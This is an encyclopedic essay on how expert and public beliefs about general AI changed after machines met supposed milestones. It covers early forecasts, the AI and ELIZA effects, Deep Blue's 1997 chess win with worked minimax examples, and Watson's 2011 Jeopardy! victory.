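# How expert and public beliefs changed after machines passed the supposed milestones of general AI

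## What a milestone was supposed to show

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. Since about 1950, AI researchers and many of their critics have pointed to particular tasks as signs of progress, such as beating the world chess champion, proving a new theorem, or passing for a person in conversation. A milestone here is a task that someone named in advance as a sign that machines had reached general intelligence or were close to it. Machines have since done many of these tasks, but people have not always drawn the conclusions that they or the previous generation had expected.

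Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between narrow and general systems. A narrow system does the one task its makers built it for and cannot apply that skill to other tasks. General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would do most of the intellectual work that people do. The people who set the early tests mostly had general AI in mind, but a narrow system turned out to be able to pass them.

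### Why researchers chose single tasks

Thinking is hard to test for because people disagree about what the word covers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think but declined to define thinking. He argued that if the word's meaning lay in common usage, a Gallup poll would have to settle the question, which he considered absurd. He asked instead whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed exchange. A task like this is useful because people who will never agree about what thinking is may still agree on whether a machine has completed the task.

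Chess has this attraction in a purer form, since checkmate leaves little to argue about. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, called chess the ideal problem to start with. He pointed out that the moves and the goal are sharply defined, that the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and that a board of separate squares suits a digital computer. He added that people generally think skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to restrict the concept of thinking further. Shannon thus anticipated most of the later dispute by several decades.

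In a popular article of the same year, *A Chess-Playing Machine*, Shannon called machine chess "of no importance in itself". He wanted a "wedge" for more significant problems, such as designing electrical filters, routing telephone calls, translating languages and performing logical deduction. Chess was a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. Passing a proxy test is weak evidence if systems without the wanted quality can pass too.

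Shannon's design gives some idea of how strong the link was. His program scores a position by adding up the pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn), with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of legal moves. It then looks a few moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. It cannot look ahead to the end of the game, because Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play, and a machine checking a million of them a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Looking ahead in this way might work for other problems, but the scoring formula applies only to chess. In a passage that Scientific American later reprinted, Shannon wrote that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn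 by its mistakes.

Others put far more weight on the game than he did. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces the old idea that chess was the summit of human intellect, and quotes the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon as saying that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would "seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, cites a later account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in which the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a few great principles lay beneath all intelligent behaviour and could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add, with hindsight, that there were always brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional, and brilliant people who played mediocre chess, so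 chess skill was only loosely linked to general intelligence even among humans.

Proving theorems had a similar standing. The Logic Theorist, a program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw in the mid-1950s, found proofs in formal logic. According to *Allen Newell*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*, its success seemed to support a belief as old as Aristotle, that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. Researchers were also interested in tasks for a more ordinary reason, which is that their work moved from one task to the next. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described a field that handles each task crudely at first and then with refinements, so that one could write its history as a map of the tasks its programs had managed.

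### The predictions of 1957

Simon and Newell were the ones who attached dates. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh with a talk that the two had prepared together, published the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reproduces the predictions. Within ten years, that is by late 1967:

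- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

The forecast about psychology concerns what scientists would write, not what a machine would do. The other three forecasts are milestones, and unusually clear ones. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

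Simon was fairly open about the evidence behind his list. He warned the audience that there were still very few successful programs for heuristic problem solving (working by rules of thumb where no guaranteed procedure exists). He mentioned the Logic Theorist and a decent checkers player, as well as a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, he believed, in the counterpoint of Palestrina. From these few examples he concluded that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

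The weak step in the argument is the inference from individual examples to a wide range of abilities. Each program did one kind of thing, and nobody had shown that a collection of such programs, or a bigger version of any of them, would do many. Newell seems to have felt this difficulty himself. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) describes how, after the first burst of activity, he turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibilities that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

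### Thinking, nearness and danger

People have drawn at least three conclusions from a machine passing a milestone: that the machine thinks, that general AI is near, and that AI is dangerous. These conclusions often appear together, but each needs its own evidence, and a person can consistently accept any one and reject the others.

Whether a machine thinks depends partly on what people mean by "think". The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* points out that Turing's prediction was about how people would use the word. He expected that within fifty years the general public would have no qualms about saying that computers think. In terms of Shannon's dilemma, he was predicting that the concept of thinking would widen to include machines.

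A milestone supports the forecast that research will soon produce general AI only to the extent that the method that passed it will carry over to other work. A program can be very successful and still provide almost no evidence for that forecast. R1, an expert system, configured customers' orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement over AI in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful programs like this one, and that few experts after about 1973 discussed machines with human-level generality as a medium-term prospect.

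There is more than one argument that AI is dangerous. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. To someone worried about this, a chess victory matters only as a hint that the general machine is coming. Good's predicted dates, which Muehlhauser collected, kept changing. His first estimate was twenty years, within a factor of 1.5, provided it happened within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. But a narrow system can also do harm if its one skill is harmful, and so can a program with no real intelligence if people trust it too much.

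### The AI effect and the ELIZA effect

Turing expected the concept of thinking to broaden, but many observers of the field report that it narrowed. McCorduck wrote in her history *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" replied, "That's not thinking" (quoted on the blog Daring Fireball, 2016). This is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

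The other well-known formulation comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who is usually misquoted as defining artificial intelligence as whatever hasn't been done yet. In *CV*, the page where he lists his adages, Tesler gives the original, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about intelligence itself, while the popular one is a joke about the label on a research field. Tesler explains that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to humans, so to them anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

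A rival explanation attributes the AI effect to understanding rather than pride. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist then at General Electric, described it in a 1962 article, reprinted in part in Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024). He credited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the idea that behaviour looks intelligent to an observer who cannot see how it comes about. Once the observer works it out, he feels a little cheated and calls the behaviour merely mechanical. Weizenbaum concluded sourly that an AI programmer's success could be measured by the share of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they stayed fooled.

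If the downgrading comes from pride, it is a bias to resist, but if it comes from learning how the program works, it might be sound, because the method is often the best evidence of what else the program could do. Some critics reject the whole charge. *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, holds that a computer does whatever people know how to order it to do, so its feats are evidence of human progress and never of thinking in the machine. Whether or not that view is right, it means no task could ever have counted, so someone who held it all along has not changed their standard.

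In a later piece for the website Edge, McCorduck wrote that the old question of whether machines could think had continued through the 1980s "until the answer was, Of course". She thought the definition of thinking was social, not scientific, and that a generation which based its identity on its intelligence had grown too old to care.

The opposite mistake is called the ELIZA effect, after a program by Weizenbaum. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes software that held typed conversations roughly in the manner of a psychotherapist. The program scans the user's sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence around it, and reassembles the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it recognises "you" and "me", keeps whatever stands between them, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat any other word in place of "hate" the same way. When it finds no keyword,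 it prints an empty remark or brings back something the user typed earlier. The therapist role was a shrewd choice because a patient who mentions a boat ride and is told "Tell me about boats" assumes the remark has a purpose, even when the program has none.

Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The habit of reading understanding into simple programs is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum saw a danger in it that did not depend on machines being intelligent. People were already making important decisions in response to computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". Shrager argues that Weizenbaum never meant to build a conversational partner and wanted a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine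 types.

Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA opens with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". It describes a reader who, after seeing how a program works, moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum then says he intends to cause this re-evaluation of ELIZA. He was deliberately using the AI effect to counter the ELIZA effect, and in this case the people who downgraded the program were right.

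### What to ask of each case

Seven later cases are documented well enough to compare by asking the same questions about each: chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, claimed passes of Turing's test, the prediction of protein structure, exams and benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for scoring AI systems), and research mathematics.

What a milestone was supposed to show depends partly on what people said in advance, and who said it. Famous quotations in this field are not reliable. Simon's 1960 remark that machines would within twenty years be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" sounds like a forecast of general AI, but Muehlhauser found that Simon went on to explain which jobs people would keep because they would still have a comparative advantage in them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human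 in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

How the machine reached the milestone also matters, because the method determines whether its success is evidence of ability at other tasks, and whether the critics who dismissed the result had a reason to.

It is hard to establish who changed their mind. The people who said in 1997 that a chess-playing machine wasn't thinking may not include anyone who said in 1957 that chess would settle the question, and if they are different people, nobody has reversed a position. The best evidence would be statements from the same person, or at least the same sort of person, before and after the milestone. There is little such evidence for the earlier cases. After Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists, Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the arrival of human-level machines until 2005.

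The last question is how funding and fear changed, though neither is a direct measure of belief. Companies paid for expert systems without expecting general AI from them. The American government cancelled its funding for machine translation after an advisory committee reported in 1966 that no machine had yet translated general scientific text, but the committee was judging only one application. People can also expect a great deal from AI without fearing it. Good's 1959 description of an explosion in machine intelligence reads more like a promise than a warning, since he said machines would then take over all the problems of science and people would no longer need to work.

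## Chess: Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997

On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. In the forty years since Simon and Newell's prediction, others had said what else a machine that could beat the world champion would have to be able to do.

### What people expected of a chess champion

The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod made a more modest case for chess than Simon, who had placed it at the core of human intellect. In 1965 Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on correspondence chess, and according to Ensmenger he called chess the drosophila of AI. Geneticists study drosophila, a fruit fly, because it is simple, easy to keep and useful for learning about other living things. By that analogy, a chess program that won every game could still be a disappointment if its makers learned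 nothing that applied elsewhere.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds, logic and self-reference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Any program that could would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. If invited to play, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and says that, if he remembers correctly, it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

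Kasparov made a similar claim in 1989, after easily beating Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports that he said a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He thought that was impossible. Both men were saying that a machine could not have this one ability without many others.

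### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue used minimax, the look-ahead method that Shannon had outlined in 1950. It built a game tree of possible moves, replies and counter-replies, and scored the positions at the ends of the branches. It then worked backwards from those scores, assuming that one player would always pick the highest score available and the other would always pick the lowest.

Suppose that White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and that Black has three replies to each. The program looks no further than that. It gives each of the nine final positions a score in pawns, with positive numbers for positions that favour White:

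| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Black's third reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +6 | +4 | 0 |
| C | −2 | +5 | +9 | −2 |

Move C could lead to White's best position, +9, but Black would choose the reply that scores −2. After B, Black can level the game. A guarantees White at least +1, so White plays A. In a deeper tree, the program works back to the current position one level at a time. It takes the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

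Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has scored A at +1 and moves on to B, where Black's first reply scores 0. Black can always choose that reply, so B cannot be worth more than 0, and the program can skip the +6 and the +4. The first reply to C, at −2, eliminates C just as quickly. The program has scored five positions instead of nine. The order of the replies was lucky, because the program would have had to score all three replies to B if the +6 and the +4 had come first.

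The saving grows quickly with depth. If every position offers b moves and the program looks d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn), plain minimax scores b^d positions. With the best possible ordering and an even d, alpha-beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1. For the small tree above, that is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

Ensmenger puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at 38. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, says that it usually searched six to eight pairs of moves deep, and much deeper in some lines. Plain minimax would have to score about 9 × 10¹⁸ positions to look six pairs ahead. Deep Blue could search up to about 200 million positions a second, so this would have taken it more than 1,400 years. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would need about six billion positions, or 30 seconds. No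 program orders its moves perfectly, but Deep Blue's 480 custom chips generated captures first, which tended to bring the best moves to the front.

Most of the machine's knowledge of chess was in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. Hoekenga reports that it used up to 8,000 features. A rook on an open file (a column with no pawn in its way) scored more than one blocked by an enemy pawn, and the blocked rook scored less still if another piece guarded that pawn. The team programmed most of these features by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and adjusted their weights when practice games exposed a fault. Deep Blue also had a library of about 4,000 opening positions and a database of every endgame with five or fewer pieces, though no game against Kasparov got down to five pieces.

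Like Shannon's simpler formula, these features were useless outside chess. The search also required fixed rules and complete information, which few practical problems have. Davis pointed out that the program could not answer "What is checkmate?"

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov later wrote in the *Time* article "The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence" that a pawn sacrifice in that game had given him his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He won three of the remaining five games and drew two to win the match 4–2.

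Kasparov's win in the first match misled people about the rematch. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six again. But IBM had roughly doubled the machine's speed and added a good deal of chess knowledge. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a well-known blunder on his seventh move and resigned after nineteen, giving Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½.

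Game 2 did the most to shape opinion. Deep Blue passed up an immediate gain in favour of a quiet positional move, and Kasparov, who couldn't believe a computer would play that way, hinted that a human had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute what looked like a human sense of danger to the machine's ordinary search running for longer. Deep Blue at first rated a move that won material highest, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper, and after about fifteen minutes the machine switched to the positional move. They add that Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn by forcing a repetition of moves. Deep Blue had allowed the repetition because it lay just beyond its search depth, and Kasparov missed it too.

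Six games are a small sample, and Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess. Doubts about whether Deep Blue was the stronger player did not matter for long, because within two decades, as Kasparov has written, a phone app could be stronger than Deep Blue.

### Downgrading chess, or promoting the machine

Hofstadter publicly changed his mind before Kasparov had lost a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in a report that The Spokesman-Review printed in February 1996, adding that he now realised it didn't. He thought Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as one can fly without flapping wings.

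This is one of the few cases in which the same person made a clear statement before and after. In 1979 Hofstadter had speculated that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. Deep Blue obviously was not generally intelligent, and it was close to beating everyone, so he had good reason to drop the speculation. It's less clear that he drew the wider lesson. He now placed music and literature above chess, and said he would find it terrible if a computer created either at an artistic level. His confidence that chess needed a whole mind had just proved misplaced, and he gave no stronger grounds for the same confidence about music. (He changed his mind again in 2023, in response to language models.)

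Davis, writing between the two matches, agreed that events had disproved the speculation but thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak, which Deep Blue could not do. Davis added that the point would stand even if a later program won. The argument is reasonable as a claim about general intelligence, but no chess result could have counted against it.

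Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his introductory AI class after the 1996 match that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake and criticised those rushing to assure the public that the machine had no intelligence at all, usually on the grounds that it searched blindly through millions of positions. He replied that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron does nothing clever either. He added that grandmasters do not know from introspection what their brains are doing. He still rated Deep Blue only a "little bit" intelligent because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won.

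McDermott's distinction helps judge the other dismissals of Deep Blue. Brute force is a poor reason to deny that a machine is intelligent, since nobody knows what the internal workings of intelligence without brute force would look like. Narrowness is a much better reason, because anyone can test for it by giving the machine a different task.

The philosopher John Searle gave a third reason, that Deep Blue didn't understand chess. He told Hoekenga that the machine was "of zero philosophical or psychological interest" and that, strictly speaking, it had never played chess, because it did not know what a knight or a rook was. He considered it a tool that people use to play chess, as an abacus is a tool for doing sums. Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay by the computer scientist David Gelernter, similarly argues that the machine has no more of a mind than a flowerpot, and on this view playing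 better chess would not have given it one.

It is unclear whether Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, had made a prediction that Deep Blue's win proved wrong. *Blues for Deep Blue*, in the Wilson Quarterly, says he predicted that formidable chess computers would remain science fiction forever. Dreyfus told Hoekenga that he had only been listing what computers could not do at the time. The day after the match, he said on television that it had no significance for whether computers would become intelligent like people, and he held the same view ten years later. He said that calling the match progress towards intelligence was like calling an ape's climb up a tree progress towards the moon.

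IBM was among those who downgraded the achievement. Shortly after the 1996 match, the Deep Blue team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, "This chess project is not AI." He explained that people call a problem AI before they understand it, and that once they understand it they can reduce it to computation. On its website, IBM also answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence.

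In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, strongly objected to IBM's claim that Deep Blue did not use AI. He conceded that IBM seemed to mean the simulation of human thought, which Deep Blue was certainly not designed to do, but said AI had always been broader than that. AI researchers had developed alpha-beta pruning and scoring by rules of thumb in the 1950s, largely for problems like chess, and Korf thought that if any techniques deserved to be called AI, these did. He suspected that unkept promises had tainted the label, including one of a computer chess champion within ten years. He warned that if every successful branch left the field, only the failures and untested ideas would remain. By 2007 he was calmer about these departures, and compared them to the way natural philosophy had split into physics, biology and the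 other sciences.

Korf's version of the AI effect is mainly commercial and has little to do with human pride. A company that wanted good publicity had a reason to avoid an unpopular label, whatever its engineers believed about minds.

A few people did come to think more highly of the machine. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, in an essay called "Be Afraid", described the victory as "the lightning flash that shows us the terrors to come". He was especially struck by game 2, and suggested that Deep Blue had passed a kind of Turing test when Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened. If Schaeffer and Plaat are right about the disputed move, Kasparov was suspicious because his idea of how computers play was outdated.

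### Whether chess led research astray

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", accepted that Deep Blue was a feat of engineering but complained that the field had wasted chess as a subject for research. McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced a little science but mostly "very fast fruit flies".

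McCarthy named methods that chess programmers had neglected. Early programs ignored unpromising moves, as people do, but around 1969 programmers found that it worked better to examine every move. They also gave up a method from an early Soviet program, which detected when a move resembled one that had already failed in a similar position. A third neglected method was to divide the board into regions and consider each separately, as people do. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where he thought humans would play almost as well as usual but existing programs would be unable to search deeply. As a remedy, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines.

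Ensmenger's history explains how this came about. Shannon had described programs that searched every move to a fixed depth and programs that followed only promising lines, and he had preferred the selective kind as closer to human play. The exhaustive kind won because it was easy to write, hard to break, and improved automatically with every faster computer. Chess also had tournaments and numerical ratings, so programmers could show steady progress at a time when much of AI could not. After an exhaustive program called Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. Ensmenger argues that this distracted researchers from more general work, and that computer chess produced very little theory.

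The case is strong for chess programming but weaker for AI as a whole, because Ensmenger does not show how much of the field's money or talent went into chess. Some evidence suggests it was never much. McCarthy recalls that in the 1970s a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, agreed that a student's chess work had wider uses but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency's support. Charles Leiserson, who led a rival chess project at MIT in the 1990s, told Hoekenga that his group had always struggled for funds because sponsors saw chess as mere game playing. His project did produce CILK, a programming language for parallel computers that scientists later used for linear algebra and biological modelling.

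The neglected methods also might not have worked. Joseph Hoane, a programmer on the IBM team, told Horgan that techniques meant to mimic human judgment had "failed miserably". McCarthy conceded that the early selective programs sometimes threw out good moves, but he complained that researchers who needed to win the next tournament had no reason to find out why.

### Money, fame and expectations

Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after game 2 and by more than $10 by the end of the match, to a new high. IBM valued its free publicity at $250 million for the 1996 match and $500 million for the rematch. *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007) gives the cost as about $5 million. Schaeffer and Plaat don't adjust for the rest of the stock market or other news about IBM, so their figures don't show how much of the rise was due to chess.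 Even if all of it was, investors were betting on IBM's computer sales, which had little to do with general AI.

The victory badly hurt chess research. Leiserson said that sponsorship, already scarce, became nearly impossible to find afterwards, and his team broke up. IBM retired the machine, refused Kasparov a rematch, and moved its designers to financial modelling and data mining. This evidence covers only one research group's recollections and one company's decisions. There seem to be no figures showing whether the match affected funding for AI in general.

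Public opinion is even harder to trace. The one relevant survey dates from three years after the match and measured how well known and popular Deep Blue was. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) describes a mail survey of 1,200 Americans, about half of whom knew of Deep Blue. Its popularity score was 9, the same as the Teletubbies' and slightly below Batman's. The survey did not cover whether people thought the machine could think or were afraid of it.

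People often say that the match barely changed expectations of general AI, and the experts who commented at the time mostly fit that description. Campbell had told Horgan in 1996, a year before his team won, that chess had no bearing on whether computers can think. McDermott revised his forecast for chess by many years but still saw no big breakthroughs on the horizon. Marvin Minsky, in MIT News' *Here & There*, called the victory a limited step and said that nobody knew how to make a machine understand even a simple children's story. Their calm was sensible because most researchers already believed that a computer would eventually beat the champion. They had only to correct their timing, and the match gave them no new method to consider.

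But these are a few people whom journalists happened to ask, and none of them gave a date for general AI both before and after the match. The gap in expert surveys from 1972 to 2005 covers the whole period. The only evidence about the general public is the impressions of observers such as the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle, who thought people in 1997 saw the computer as playing more like a person than it had the year before. The clearest change was among chess players. Hoekenga notes that in 1987 one in four members of the US Chess Federation refused to play computers in tournaments, and that by 2007 both grandmasters and amateurs were training with them.

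## Jeopardy!: Watson wins, 2011

In February 2011 an IBM computer called Watson beat the two most successful human players of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. Its opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, and Brad Rutter, who had never lost to a human opponent. Over two games Watson won $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600. On most clues the first contestant to press the buzzer gets to answer, winning the clue's dollar value if right and losing the same amount if wrong.

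### Why a quiz came after chess

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains that IBM wanted a challenge that would interest the public as much as Deep Blue had and be more relevant to its business. Language seemed to avoid the main weakness of chess as a test. Perrone points out in *What is Watson* (2011) that the rules of chess define everything in the game, whereas words get their meaning from human experience, which a computer cannot draw on. *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns, hints and missing information, so answering them seemed to require understanding language.

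The range of subjects also made it impossible to prepare the answers in advance. In a sample of 20,000 old clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 types of answer (a country, a film, a chess manoeuvre), and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Watson could answer fewer than 2% of the clues just by looking up the answer in a database.

Unlike chess, which had forty years of predictions behind it, Jeopardy! became a milestone mostly because IBM chose it. IBM's engineers wrote in 2010 that a win would not "close the book" on question answering the way Deep Blue may have for chess. Many of their colleagues doubted that they could win. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that executives had offered it around the company for several years and that most people thought it was impossible. After the team spent four weeks adapting IBM's existing question-answering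 system to the quiz, the system got 13% of the clues right. Winning contestants typically got to answer 40–50% of the clues and were right on 85–95% of those.

### How Watson answered a clue

One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Nixon.

Watson first worked out the clue's grammar and looked for the word that the answer would replace, which here is "He". It then searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. Including the right answer mattered more at this stage than excluding wrong ones, because Watson could not recover an answer it had missed. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. A quick check, for instance of whether a candidate was the right type of thing, cut the list to about 100.

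Watson searched again for each remaining candidate, adding its name to the words of the clue. For Nixon it found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs assessed evidence of this kind. One counted the words shared by the clue and the passage, giving more weight to rare words, and another measured the longest matching sequences, such as the date. Both scored Ford about as highly as Nixon, since both names are in the sentence. A program that compared grammatical structure could score Nixon higher, because the clue was about the person who received the pardon.

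Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, describe how the system turned these scores into a confidence. It multiplied each score x by a weight w and added up the results, together with a constant:

E = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₀

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

Watson learned the weights from about 25,000 old clues with known answers. The numbers below are invented, with weights of 1, 1 and 4 and a constant of −4:

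| Candidate | Shared words | Matching sequence | Matching structure | E | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 79% |
| Ford | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.9 | 13% |

Watson's last decision on each clue was whether to buzz. If a clue is worth V dollars and Watson's confidence is p, answering gains pV − (1 − p)V on average, or (2p − 1)V, which is positive whenever p is above 50%. At 79% confidence, answering a $1,000 clue gains $580 on average. Watson adjusted its threshold to the state of the game, and near the end it simulated the remaining play to see whether a risk was worth taking. The whole process took two hours per clue on one processor, and about three seconds on the 2,880 that IBM eventually used.

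None of these steps required a general grasp of language, and when puns caused trouble, the team wrote a program for puns. One clue asked for the "holy" Minnesota city that has a Bethel College and a seminary. Perrone shows that Watson scored South Bend higher than Saint Paul, because South Bend also has a Bethel College and a seminary, though it is in Indiana. The team fixed this by adding a scorer that connected "holy" with Saint Paul. A viewer who heard only the right answer would naturally think the machine had understood the pun.

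Watson was still much less narrow than Deep Blue. In 2008 the team tried it on the plainer factual questions of TREC, a long-running competition for search and question-answering systems. Watson got about 35% right without changes and more than 60% after a few weeks of adaptation. Two older systems designed for those questions scored under 50%.

### Toronto and the buzzer

Watson made its best-known mistake in the final round of the first game, when every contestant has to answer. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city with one airport named after a Second World War hero and another after a battle. Both humans correctly answered Chicago, while Watson answered Toronto, followed by five question marks.

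The New Atlantis (2011) notes that no word in the clue pointed strongly to Chicago, but that anyone who knows about Toronto's airports knows it isn't an American city. Watson had learned to give categories little weight because they are often misleading. Perrone gives the example of a "U.S. Cities" clue whose answer is the Erie Canal. According to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2015), Watson's confidence was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. On an ordinary clue it would not have answered, and it had bet only $947. Watson lacked knowledge that most adults have, but it correctly estimated that its answer was probably wrong.

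Watson's advantage on the buzzer is a better reason to discount the result. Jennings wrote in Slate that the fastest thumb wins more games than the fastest brain, and that Watson's timing was perfect whenever it was confident. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) suggested that IBM should have delayed Watson's buzzer by a tenth of a second. According to a commenter on Aaronson's blog, Ferrucci replied that people could hear the host and anticipate when the buzzers would go live. Two games were too few to show how much of the margin was due to speed. The team's tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence of ability. By 2010 Watson could answer 70% of such clues and get about 85% of those right, which put it among the winning humans.

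### What people took the win to show

Jennings had expected Watson to rely on shallow tricks. When IBM's programmers explained how it worked, it sounded uncomfortably like his own method of picking out key words, searching his memory for associations and checking them against the context. He wrote that he and Rutter were the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to the new machines, and that they wouldn't be the last. He also joked about Watson becoming sentient and finding the nuclear launch codes, but he thought that was years away.

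Searle drew the opposite conclusion in the Wall Street Journal, under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". Warthen, in *Just FYI*, quotes the essay's main argument, Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for manipulating them. He might give good answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them, and Searle holds that a computer is in the same position. As with Deep Blue, better play could not have refuted this argument. Jennings's account, which rests only on introspection, partly answers Searle, since a human champion may also work by association.

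Hofstadter objected to the purpose of such machines. In a profile excerpted by Longreads, he says that we learn nothing about how people play chess from Deep Blue, and that he never wanted to pass off "some fancy program's behavior for intelligence". That passage is not about Watson, but Watson would also fail his standard, because IBM built it to win, not to explain how people understand a clue.

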